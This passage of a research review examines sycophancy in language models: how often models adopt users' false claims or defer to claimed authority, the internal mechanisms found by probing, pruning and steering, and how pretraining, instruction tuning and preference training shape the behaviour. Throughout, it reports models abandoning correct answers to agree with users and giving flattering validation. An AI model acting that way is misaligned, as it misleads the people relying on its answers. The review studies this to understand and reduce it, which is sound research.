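Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, seem to contradict this account. In their tests, seven open models, mostly with about 7 billion weights, adopted a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Self-described experts had about as much influence as self-described beginners, and the researchers concluded that models do not represent authority at all.

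Their own tables suggest a narrower conclusion. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts in which the opinion belonged to a third person ("they believe"), again with different levels of expertise. Here is how often the four instruction-tuned models adopted the wrong opinion:

| Model | User, beginner | User, expert | Third person, beginner | Third person, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
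| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

A third person's expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 percentage points in these models, while the user's own claimed expertise did not raise it in any of them. The other three models showed no consistent increase for third-person experts. Wang and colleagues also presented a plot of late-layer activations as evidence that models ignore authority. The activations for different levels of expertise overlapped along the main directions of variation, but such a plot can easily miss a smaller difference.

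Rank had a stronger effect in medicine. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added a wrong hint to medical licensing questions and attributed it to people of different ranks. On questions Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly without a hint, a board-certified physician's hint cut its accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Hints from higher-ranked people also reduced accuracy more in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

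Prompt order may explain part of the difference between these studies, since Joswin and colleagues put the claim after the question and Wang and colleagues put it before. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim to the end increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues' third-person experts had an effect even with the claim at the start, so the more likely reason is that models respond more to other people's credentials than to the user's description of themselves. They may treat self-description as weak evidence, or the user's opinion may already have so much influence that credentials add little.

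The user does have some special influence. Wang and colleagues found that first-person opinions produced 13.6 percentage points more agreement than third-person ones, on average across all seven of their models. Shapira and colleagues also found this influence when they compared users with neutral third parties.

### Whether the wrong claim erases the right answer

Joswin and colleagues argue that an authority's hint erases the right answer inside the model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the right letter from the model's activations on prompts without a hint. On questions where a physician's hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probe's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% in the late layers, well below the 25% expected by chance.

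This result doesn't establish that the model's knowledge was erased. When a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it gives, so the probe may have learned to predict the model's answer. One of the paper's examples suggests that the knowledge survived. Given a physician's wrong hint about a diabetic patient, Gemma still worked out the right laboratory values, then chose an option that contradicted them.

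Joswin and colleagues find that the hint takes over at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues found that the same two models start to retrieve any answer at these layers, whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. The most likely interpretation is that the hint redirects ordinary retrieval, although neither team tested the other's prompts.

### Whether the user will see the answer

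A model might still go along with a user for approval, without treating the user's claim as evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. To check that the models had understood the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and gave them a separate choice in which one option earned points only if the user saw the reply.

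This is good evidence that the model does not calculate, in each conversation, whether agreement will win approval. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreement learned from approval during training, because a habit can persist when there is no approval to win. In both versions the model was also told that only correctness counted, which may have weakened any approval-seeking from the start.

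### Removing a thousand weights

If the same mechanism handles suggestions from users and from other sources, a model that resists one should tend to resist the other. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern in a test where half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. But this comparison can't establish a shared mechanism, because a model that is more confident in its answers would resist both even if the mechanisms were separate.

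The researchers therefore intervened inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each, they collected 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. In half, the user named a wrong answer, and in the other half, the user only doubted the right one. They wanted to find weights whose removal would make these sycophantic replies less likely.

Let ℓ be the negative log-probability of a reply, so a larger ℓ means a less likely reply. Setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

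−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which ℓ changes as w increases. If w is 0.02 and this rate is −5, removing the weight should raise ℓ by 0.1 and make the reply about 10% less likely. Averaging the estimate over the sycophantic replies gives each weight a score.

Shapira and colleagues used a second set of examples, containing ordinary instructions and factual questions without any user opinion, to protect the weights whose removal would most disturb normal replies. They then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights that ranked highest for sycophancy, about one in ten million of those eligible. They used the formula only to choose the weights, and the results below come from running the pruned models.

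On new questions with the same kinds of remark, the share of answers in which the model yielded to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. The reduction also held for another set of questions and for new phrasings. When the user argued for the wrong answer, Llama's rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices made almost no difference. The models kept most of their other abilities, though Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

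The pruned models also responded less to reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to choose which weights to prune mentioned a reliable source. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it asserted.

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
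| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In the last two rows, the model's initial answer was wrong, so following a reliable source would have been a warranted update. Pruning removed 53% of the effect of such corrections in Llama, but only 35% of the effect of a user's false claims. The balance was better in Qwen, where pruning removed 25% of the effect of corrections and 42% of the effect of false claims. The loss of useful updating therefore varies considerably between models, and a more selective intervention may be possible. Corrections also still affected the pruned models' answers. A shift of 2.86 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 17.

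In Llama, the results for doubt again differed somewhat from those for false claims. Pruning reduced the effect of a user's doubt about a right answer by only 11%, though half the examples used to choose which weights to prune involved doubt. This is consistent with the separate heads that Chen and colleagues found in the same model. In Qwen, however, the effect of doubt fell by 39%, about as much as the effect of a false claim.

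### Finding the same weights from other sources

Shapira and colleagues then chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt, and compared them with the weights chosen from sycophancy.

| Comparison with the sycophancy weights | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Claims from reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
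| Plain factual recall | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Two random selections of this size would almost never share even one weight, so an overlap of about a third is far above chance. But this is less than half the overlap the researchers found when they repeated the sycophancy selection. Much of what the method finds may therefore be specific to users or to their phrasing.

Part of the overlap may also come from the prompt format, since the sycophancy and source examples both added a claim about one option to a multiple-choice question. Some of the shared weights could handle any prompt in which a sentence points to an option, whether or not the model treats that sentence as evidence. The factual-recall comparison doesn't rule this out, because its questions had neither options nor added claims. A better control would use prompts that mention an option without endorsing it.

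### Why the flipped-label case remains open

Weights that help a model follow claims might also help it learn from examples. Shapira and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels for film reviews and news topics with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model had to learn their meanings from eight or twelve examples. After pruning, Llama's score went from 90% to 88% on the reviews and from 42% to 43% on the news topics. Qwen's rose from 62% to 68% and from 35% to 39%.

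With only 100 test items per task, changes of a few points are weak evidence. Qwen also started not far above chance, which is 50% for the reviews and 25% for the news topics, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The clearest result is Llama's on the reviews, where its ability to learn from examples barely declined.

But arbitrary labels don't conflict with a prior, whereas learning flipped labels also requires the model to set aside their usual meaning. In the log-odds formula for learning from examples, the arbitrary-label test measures the effect of the evidence when the prior log-odds are close to zero. Pruning could leave the model's ability to learn arbitrary labels intact and still make it harder for the model to overcome a strong prior.

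Testing the pruned models on flipped labels would help settle this. If they followed the flipped labels less often than the original models, the removed weights would probably support overriding priors in general. If they followed them just as often, the weights would seem to deal specifically with statements that name or reject an answer, which the in-context examples do not do. Shapira and colleagues report no such test.

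The link to retrieved documents is closer, because some of the reliable sources in the pruning experiments were textbooks and encyclopedias that contradicted the model's answer. But these were single sentences, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a model handles a full passage. Pruning weights that support updating would also probably make a model more likely to ignore a correct document, because a model that does this already updates too little.

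### Is sycophancy one thing?

The shared weights are involved in factual sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that pruning did not consistently affect two other behaviours also called sycophancy: excessive praise for a user's work and excessive validation of a user's choices. Llama's average rate of positive feedback was 49.4% before pruning and 49.9% after, while Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. Both models' average rates on the validation tests stayed above 90%.

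*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* provides more direct evidence that praise is separate from agreement. The researchers found directions in the residual stream for praise, for agreement with a user's false claim and for genuine agreement with a true one, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-30B, the similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The similarity between the two kinds of agreement started at 0.99 but fell to 0.07 by layer 25.

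Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by only 1.0 point. This seems to show that developers can suppress sycophancy without losing anything useful, contrary to the pruning results.

The two findings are compatible because they come from measuring different things. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* mainly uses questions whose answers the model already knows. Genuine agreement then means confirming a true claim without changing an answer, so this doesn't test whether the model can accept a correction. Genuine and sycophantic agreement also differ only in whether the claim is true, so their directions may diverge because the model represents truth rather than because it has two mechanisms for agreeing. The researchers leave the relation to honesty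 open. On harder questions whose answers the model did not necessarily know, steering was still selective but much less so.

Agreeing with a user may itself involve more than one mechanism. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared factual sycophancy with cases in which a model drops a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. They trained probes to recognize one kind and tested them on the other. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5.

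In Gemma-3-12B, probes trained on one kind of sycophancy scored 0.87 and 0.91 on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, they scored only 0.61 and 0.70, though they scored above 0.9 on the kind they were trained on. The steering vectors for the two kinds had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Some of this may reflect differences between the two sets of conversations, as Baez and colleagues acknowledge, but steering showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, either vector changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally well, while in Llama each worked much better on its own kind.

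Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the two models in which Shapira and colleagues found that factual sycophancy shares weights with updating from reliable sources. In that model, agreeing with a user's false factual claim may have more in common with updating from a textbook than with endorsing the user's politics. This is an inference, because one study compared weights and the other activations.

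## How each stage of training shifts the balance

The experiments on attention heads and pruned weights used finished models. Researchers can also compare a model with versions saved earlier in training, or train small models on text they control, to find out when a model starts to rely more on stored facts, documents or what users say.

### What the pretraining text teaches

In pretraining, a model only predicts the next token, so any preference between memory and context must come from patterns in the text. To find out which patterns matter, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. Throughout training, they tested whether a model could recall these people's details unaided, whether it could read new people's details from a paragraph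 in the prompt, and which answer it gave when a paragraph contradicted what it had learned.

Models trained on documents in which each detail appeared only once learned to recall facts but not to read them from the prompt. Kim and colleagues then made documents that described three people twice each, in different words and shuffled order. A model has to recall a detail the first time it appears but can copy it the second time. Models trained on these documents learned to copy first and to recall later. When a paragraph in the prompt contradicted a stored fact, they consistently followed the paragraph, even though they gave the stored fact a probability of about 99.8% when the paragraph was absent.

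A few errors in the text reversed this preference. The researchers changed 1% of the details in the first paragraph of each document and left the later paragraphs correct, so copying from the first paragraph would be right about 99% of the time. By the end of training, the model gave the right detail a probability of about 99.7% from memory. This made memory slightly more reliable than copying, and the model came to prefer it. But the model also lost much of its ability to use new information in the text. It answered only 31.5% of questions about new people correctly from their paragraphs, and raising the error rate to 10% lowered this to 14.1%.

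In the experiments so far, every person had appeared equally often. Kim and colleagues next made some people much more common than others, with the person ranked r appearing in proportion to 1/r, roughly as word frequencies vary in natural language. With 1% errors, accuracy on new people rose from 31.5% to 84.0%, presumably because the model never learned the rare people well and had to keep using the paragraphs about them. When its stored answers conflicted with the paragraph, the model came to rely on the stored answers for the most common people and on the paragraph for the rarest. Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern with famous and obscure subjects in much larger models. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had already proposed skewed data as a way for one model to learn common classes in its weights and still learn rare ones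 from context.

Skew alone did not produce this pattern. A model trained on skewed text without errors gave the stored answer about the most common people only 19.5% of the time and the paragraph's answer 69.5% of the time. A model trained with 1% errors gave the stored answer 97.0% of the time and the paragraph's answer 1.75% of the time. This preference was hard to undo after training. Doubling the output of the attention heads that copy from the prompt raised the rate of answers from the paragraph only to 17.5%.

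These models and biographies are much simpler than real ones, so 1% is unlikely to be a general threshold. But versions of Pythia saved during training show the same sequence as Kim and colleagues' models trained on text with errors. They learned to use the prompt before they could recall capitals. At first they followed false capitals in the prompt, but later they kept the stored ones. The larger Pythia models ended with a stronger preference for stored facts. Kim and colleagues warn that heavy cleaning of training text could remove useful repetition and inconsistency. Their warning may not apply to removing duplicate documents, because the repetition in their experiments was within a document.

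### Base models and their tuned versions

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning made models rely less on the prompt when it contained a short false statement, even though this tuning trains models to do what the prompt asks. They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradicted facts about sports, languages, company headquarters and capitals. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

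| Model | One false sentence, base | One false sentence, tuned | Coherent false passage, base | Coherent false passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more sceptical of bare contradictions but leaves them open to well-written falsehoods. They point out that this scepticism could also make a model reject a true update if a document states it too briefly.

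Another possible explanation is that tuning weakens a model's habit of repeating text without making it any more doubtful about the claim. A typical short prompt stated that Russia's capital was Tokyo, then began the same sentence again and stopped before the city's name, so a model could complete it just by continuing the repetition. The tuned models also received this prompt as plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. The passages repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with an explicit question, so they differed from the short prompts in more than coherence.

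To see whether tuning had created a new mechanism, the researchers ranked each model's attention heads by how much a small change in a head's output would move the log-odds between the two answers. On the single-sentence prompts, eight or nine of each tuned model's top ten heads were also in its base model's top ten, whereas two random sets of ten would rarely share more than one. Only two or three heads per family switched which source they favoured. The connections between components changed more. Of the connections in either version's top 50, 61% were in both for Llama, 54% for Gemma and 39% for Qwen.

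Ablation confirmed that these heads affect the answer. Suppressing the five strongest context heads lowered the rate of false answers in the base models by 31 percentage points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. In the tuned models, which started with lower rates, the drops were 10, 12 and 34 points. Suppressing random heads from the same layers changed the rate by no more than three points on average.

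Pandere and colleagues argue from this that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads instead of replacing them. They have good evidence that the same heads remain important, but it doesn't show that changes in the heads' strength caused the drop of 41 to 50 points in the table. On average, the heads' balance between memory and context hardly changed. A more direct test, which they leave for later, would be to patch activations from a base model into its tuned version. Their models also have only 3 to 4 billion weights and answered with a single token. Larger models might change more.

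### Why reliance on the prompt can rise and then fall

A model's use of supplied evidence can rise and then fall during instruction tuning, which a comparison of only the start and end can miss. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during tuning. On questions about invented world events, the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that came from the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% early on, then gradually declined. The decline often began well before the model had seen all the training examples once, while its scores on standard tests were still improving. The same rise and fall appeared in Pythia and Mistral, and with three different tuning datasets.

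Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose passages the model doesn't need. The model has to read the passage to answer that Emmy loved playing the violin, but it may be able to answer the same question about Einstein from memory. Training on the Einstein example therefore rewards recall as well as reading.

This order arises because each training example pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose p for "violin" starts at 0.1 in Emmy's example and 0.6 in Einstein's. The pushes are then proportional to 0.9 and 0.4, so Emmy's example dominates and the model learns to read the answer from the context. Once p has reached 0.98 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein, the pushes are proportional to 0.02 and 0.2. Einstein's example now dominates, and the model can improve on it by relying more on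 memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer.

They also tested the explanation by changing Llama-2-7B's training data. Removing every example about countries or capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the decline was not just a result of memorizing more of those facts. Neither did keeping only examples that came with a passage. But when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage, the decline almost disappeared. The same filter eliminated the decline on a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. This is strong evidence that redundant passages cause the decline, at least in models of this size.

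### Where the comparisons clash

Kim and colleagues also compared base models with tuned versions, and their result seems to contradict that of Pandere and colleagues. After instruction tuning on a dataset called Tülu, Pythia-6.9B followed false capitals 78% of the time, up from 5%, and OLMo-7B did so 72% of the time, up from 39%.

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) also found that tuning made models more likely to accept false text from a user. They presented the same false paragraph either as a message from the user or as something the model had written earlier, rather than comparing a user's opinion with a document. The next table shows how often a model gave the paragraph's answer to search-engine questions that it could answer correctly unaided.

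| Model | User's message, base | User's message, tuned | Model's own message, base | Model's own message, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

Han and colleagues describe this as a shift of trust from the assistant to the user. That fits Llama-3-8B, but tuning made the other three models more accepting of both. The prompt also told the models to answer "based on the document", so a model that had become better at following instructions would give more false answers even if it trusted users no more than before.

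The studies agree that most tuned models usually follow a false but coherent paragraph or passage when nothing tells them to doubt it. They disagree about single false sentences, possibly because their prompts differed. Their baselines also differed widely. The base models that Pandere and colleagues tested followed a false sentence 65% to 87% of the time, while base Pythia followed one only 5% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues found that such rates depend heavily on how the question is worded.

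The amount of tuning may also matter. A model tested near the peak that Goyal and colleagues found would look more reliant on the prompt than its base version, but it might not if tested later. This can't fully explain the conflicting results, because they also saw the decline in Pythia-6.9B on the Tülu data.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that instruction fine-tuning can make models worse at finding information in a user's text. They link this decline to the markers that separate turns in a chat. According to an earlier version of their paper, few examples in three tuning datasets required information from the user's text, so models may have learned to give it less weight. Pandere and colleagues used no such markers, so the markers can't explain their results.

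In these results, tuned models seem to respond more to signs of what the user wants, such as an instruction to use the document. The results don't support a general shift towards either memory or the prompt. A general shift towards the prompt also doesn't fit the earlier finding that tuning strengthens reliance on the usual meanings of flipped labels.

### How rewarding agreement could amplify sycophancy

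The best-known explanation of sycophancy is preference training. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites OpenAI's account among reports that attribute the problem to too much weight on short-term preference signals. The episode supports the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of preferences from everything else that changed in the update.

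Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when preference training should increase agreement with false claims. They assume that training maximizes a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each response y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y):

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here β sets how hard training pursues the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with the user's false claim earns a reward r_A and every response that corrects it earns r_C. The formula then reduces to

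new log-odds of agreeing = starting log-odds + β(r_A − r_C)

Suppose a model starts by agreeing 30% of the time and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction. Agreement rises to 41% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 4. A model that starts at 1% would reach only about 7% with β = 4. If correction earned the higher reward, agreement would fall.

Preference training therefore amplifies sycophancy only if the reward favours agreement, and it has little effect if the starting model almost never agrees. Real rewards also vary between responses, so when β is large, a few agreeable responses with very high rewards can outweigh a higher average reward for corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, though not on every prompt. Their theory explains how an existing tendency to agree could grow, but not where it comes from.

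### Measuring sycophancy at each stage

Yang and colleagues found that by the end of instruction tuning, sycophancy was already near the level it reached later. They used three kinds of test. In the first, a simulated user disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, starting with a simple objection and escalating to arguments with citations. The second measured how often the model sided with the user's stated views on philosophy, politics and language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third scored advice for excessive validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's assumptions.

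| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
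| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Sycophantic advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after instruction tuning came later, when OLMo 3's rate of siding with users rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

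Still, the ratio of two scores can understate the effect of preference training. Tülu 3's opinion score after instruction tuning was 92% of its score after preference training, but the base model already scored 72.1%. Preference training contributed 7.2 points of the 19.9-point rise from there, or more than a third.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Instruction data and preference data activated it to a broadly similar degree on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every model family were instruction datasets.

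Preference training could have a substantial effect with far fewer examples, because it is based on the difference between a preferred response and a rejected one. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones. These comparisons therefore don't show how much each stage contributed.

### A firmer answer is not always less open to influence

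In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers disagree about which training stage sycophancy comes from partly because they measured different behaviours. They tested 13 saved versions of models from five training histories, mainly with about 7 or 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the model's own answer against a wrong one, before and after adding a remark in favour of the wrong one. They call the drop in log-odds the remark's push.

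A tuned model can change its answers less often than its base model solely because its answers start with larger leads over the second-best option. Suppose the base model's answer leads by 1 unit of log-odds and the tuned model's by 5. A remark that shifts both by 2 toward the second-best option changes only the base model's answer. Later training did increase these leads, to about 2 to 20 times their size in the base models. Larger leads would also make wrong answers harder to correct.

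Yao and colleagues found that every base model already responded to a remark when it came before the question, and that a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. They made ten such comparisons on four datasets. The base and released versions agreed on which remark had more effect in 196 of 200 cases. Yao and colleagues conclude that models acquire this kind of deference in pretraining.

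Some of the apparent trust in a source may arise simply because the prompt repeats an option. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B. The pruning experiments did not include this control.

The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models gave up at most a fifth of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of the firmest. Yao and colleagues therefore trace this behaviour to later training. It had appeared by the end of instruction tuning in both training histories where they could test that stage.

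The change was much larger when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the tuned models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. In most of the models, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent a switch, which Yao and colleagues interpret as compliance rather than a response to evidence. Qwen2.5 was an exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers. However, the models could answer only with a letter, so they had no chance to argue or check their work.

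These results seem to conflict with the high rates at which base models gave up correct answers in the table above. Both studies include the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is the starting point for Tülu 3. This base model gave up 59% of its correct answers when the user argued, about half when the user named another answer, and no more than 20% when the user only expressed doubt. The formats also differed, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that models respond differently to doubt and stated opinions.

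In both studies, preference training then made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers, but made the OLMo models (OLMo 2 in one study, OLMo 3 in the other) more likely to do so. The effect apparently depends on the developer's data and methods, as the theory of reward gaps would predict. Preference training played a larger role in a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, in which yielding to similar challenges grew mainly at that stage.

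Even a full set of saved versions can't completely separate the effects of each stage. Yang and colleagues note that leading commercial models wrote much of the instruction data, and those models had already been through preference training. A model could therefore pick up a habit of agreement from its instruction data that another model had learned from human ratings. In a stage-by-stage comparison, that habit would look like an effect of instruction tuning.

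## Training fixes for each failure

Developers can also train a model to avoid a specific failure. They collect prompts that cause it, decide which answer is right for each, and adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. The training examples contain the answers but not the reasons for them, so the model may learn a different rule from the one its developers intended.

Suppose a prompt contains a current atlas page that lists Canberra as Australia's capital, and the user adds, "I believe the answer is Sydney." Training rewards the model for answering Canberra. The model could earn that reward by copying the answer from the retrieved document, by ignoring whatever the user says, or by comparing the evidence for the two answers. We would have to test it on other prompts to find out which rule it had learned.

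| Prompt | Trust the context | Ignore this cue | Weigh the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current atlas gives Canberra; user believes Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Old atlas gives Canberra; user pastes a later official notice that the capital has moved to Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Joke web page gives Sydney; user states no view | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |

### Altered and irrelevant passages

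An early fix for models that favor what they learned in training over a supplied document was to train them on both passages they should follow and passages they should ignore. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*. One of their passages said that the Warsaw Pact countries met in Hungary in 1991 to disband the alliance. They changed Hungary to Russia and trained the model to answer "Russia (from context)". When a passage didn't answer the question, they trained the model to repeat the answer it had given without the passage, right or wrong, followed by "(irrelevant context)".

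The experiments compared KAFT with a common fine-tuning method on T5 and PaLM models with 3 to 540 billion weights. The common method trains the model to give the true answer whether or not the passage supports it. On altered passages about well-known facts, the largest PaLM followed the passage 24 times as often after KAFT as after the common method. It was also six times better at not taking an answer from an irrelevant passage.

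The common training method seems to have caused much of the models' tendency to ignore altered passages. PaLM-62B followed these passages only 15% of the time after training with it. Li and colleagues raised this to 52% without training on any altered passages, mainly by ensuring that a passage supported the target answer whenever the model was meant to use it. Adding altered passages in KAFT made models slightly worse at disregarding irrelevant ones, but the models rarely memorized the false answers.

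KAFT trains a model to rely on the context if it contains an answer. The training data included no passages that answered the question but came from an unreliable source, so KAFT doesn't train the model to judge reliability.

Training can fail to teach even the simpler judgment of whether a passage answers the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on pairs of passages that differed only in the key information. Most models answered too readily. Gemma-4-31B, for example, answered 23% of the questions whose passage lacked the information and declined 7% of those whose passage had it. When the researchers trained models with answerable items from one source and unanswerable items from another, the models could learn to recognize the source instead of checking the passage. A larger share of answerable items in the training data also made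 models answer without support more often, while a larger share of unanswerable items made them decline more often when they should have answered.

### Preferring the passage to the stored fact

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of responses to questions about passages containing false claims. According to one passage, the footballer Bobby Moore was American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country. The preferred response uses the passage to reach the answer Komšić, and the rejected response uses real facts to reach Charles III.

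They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Let d be the rise since training began in the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. The loss for each pair is then

loss = −ln(sigmoid(β·d))

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 at the start, when d is zero, and 0.05 once d reaches 3. The loss depends only on which response the researchers preferred, and they always preferred the passage's answer.

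The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer on the researchers' own benchmark, ConFiQA.

| Model | One false fact, before | One false fact, after | Several false facts, before | Several false facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 38.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 21.7% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 14.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 10.0% | 54.9% |

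The starting rates were probably low partly because Bi and colleagues made the passages by swapping names in accurate descriptions of well-known subjects. GPT-4o followed the passage on only 12% of the questions with one false fact, far less often than recent models follow fluent false documents.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised Qwen2-7B's rate only from 24.0% to 24.8%. Bi and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from comparing two responses. But KAFT also used ordinary fine-tuning and had large effects, so this baseline may have been weak. Presenting the passage as someone's stated opinion and instructing the model to follow it raised the rate to 58.0% without any training.

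To check for side effects, the researchers tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without any passages. Scores on its main multiple-choice measure changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 percentage points, which is good evidence that the models kept their stored knowledge. This result doesn't show whether they could still reject a bad document, and neither does the main test, because it always counted following a false passage as a success.

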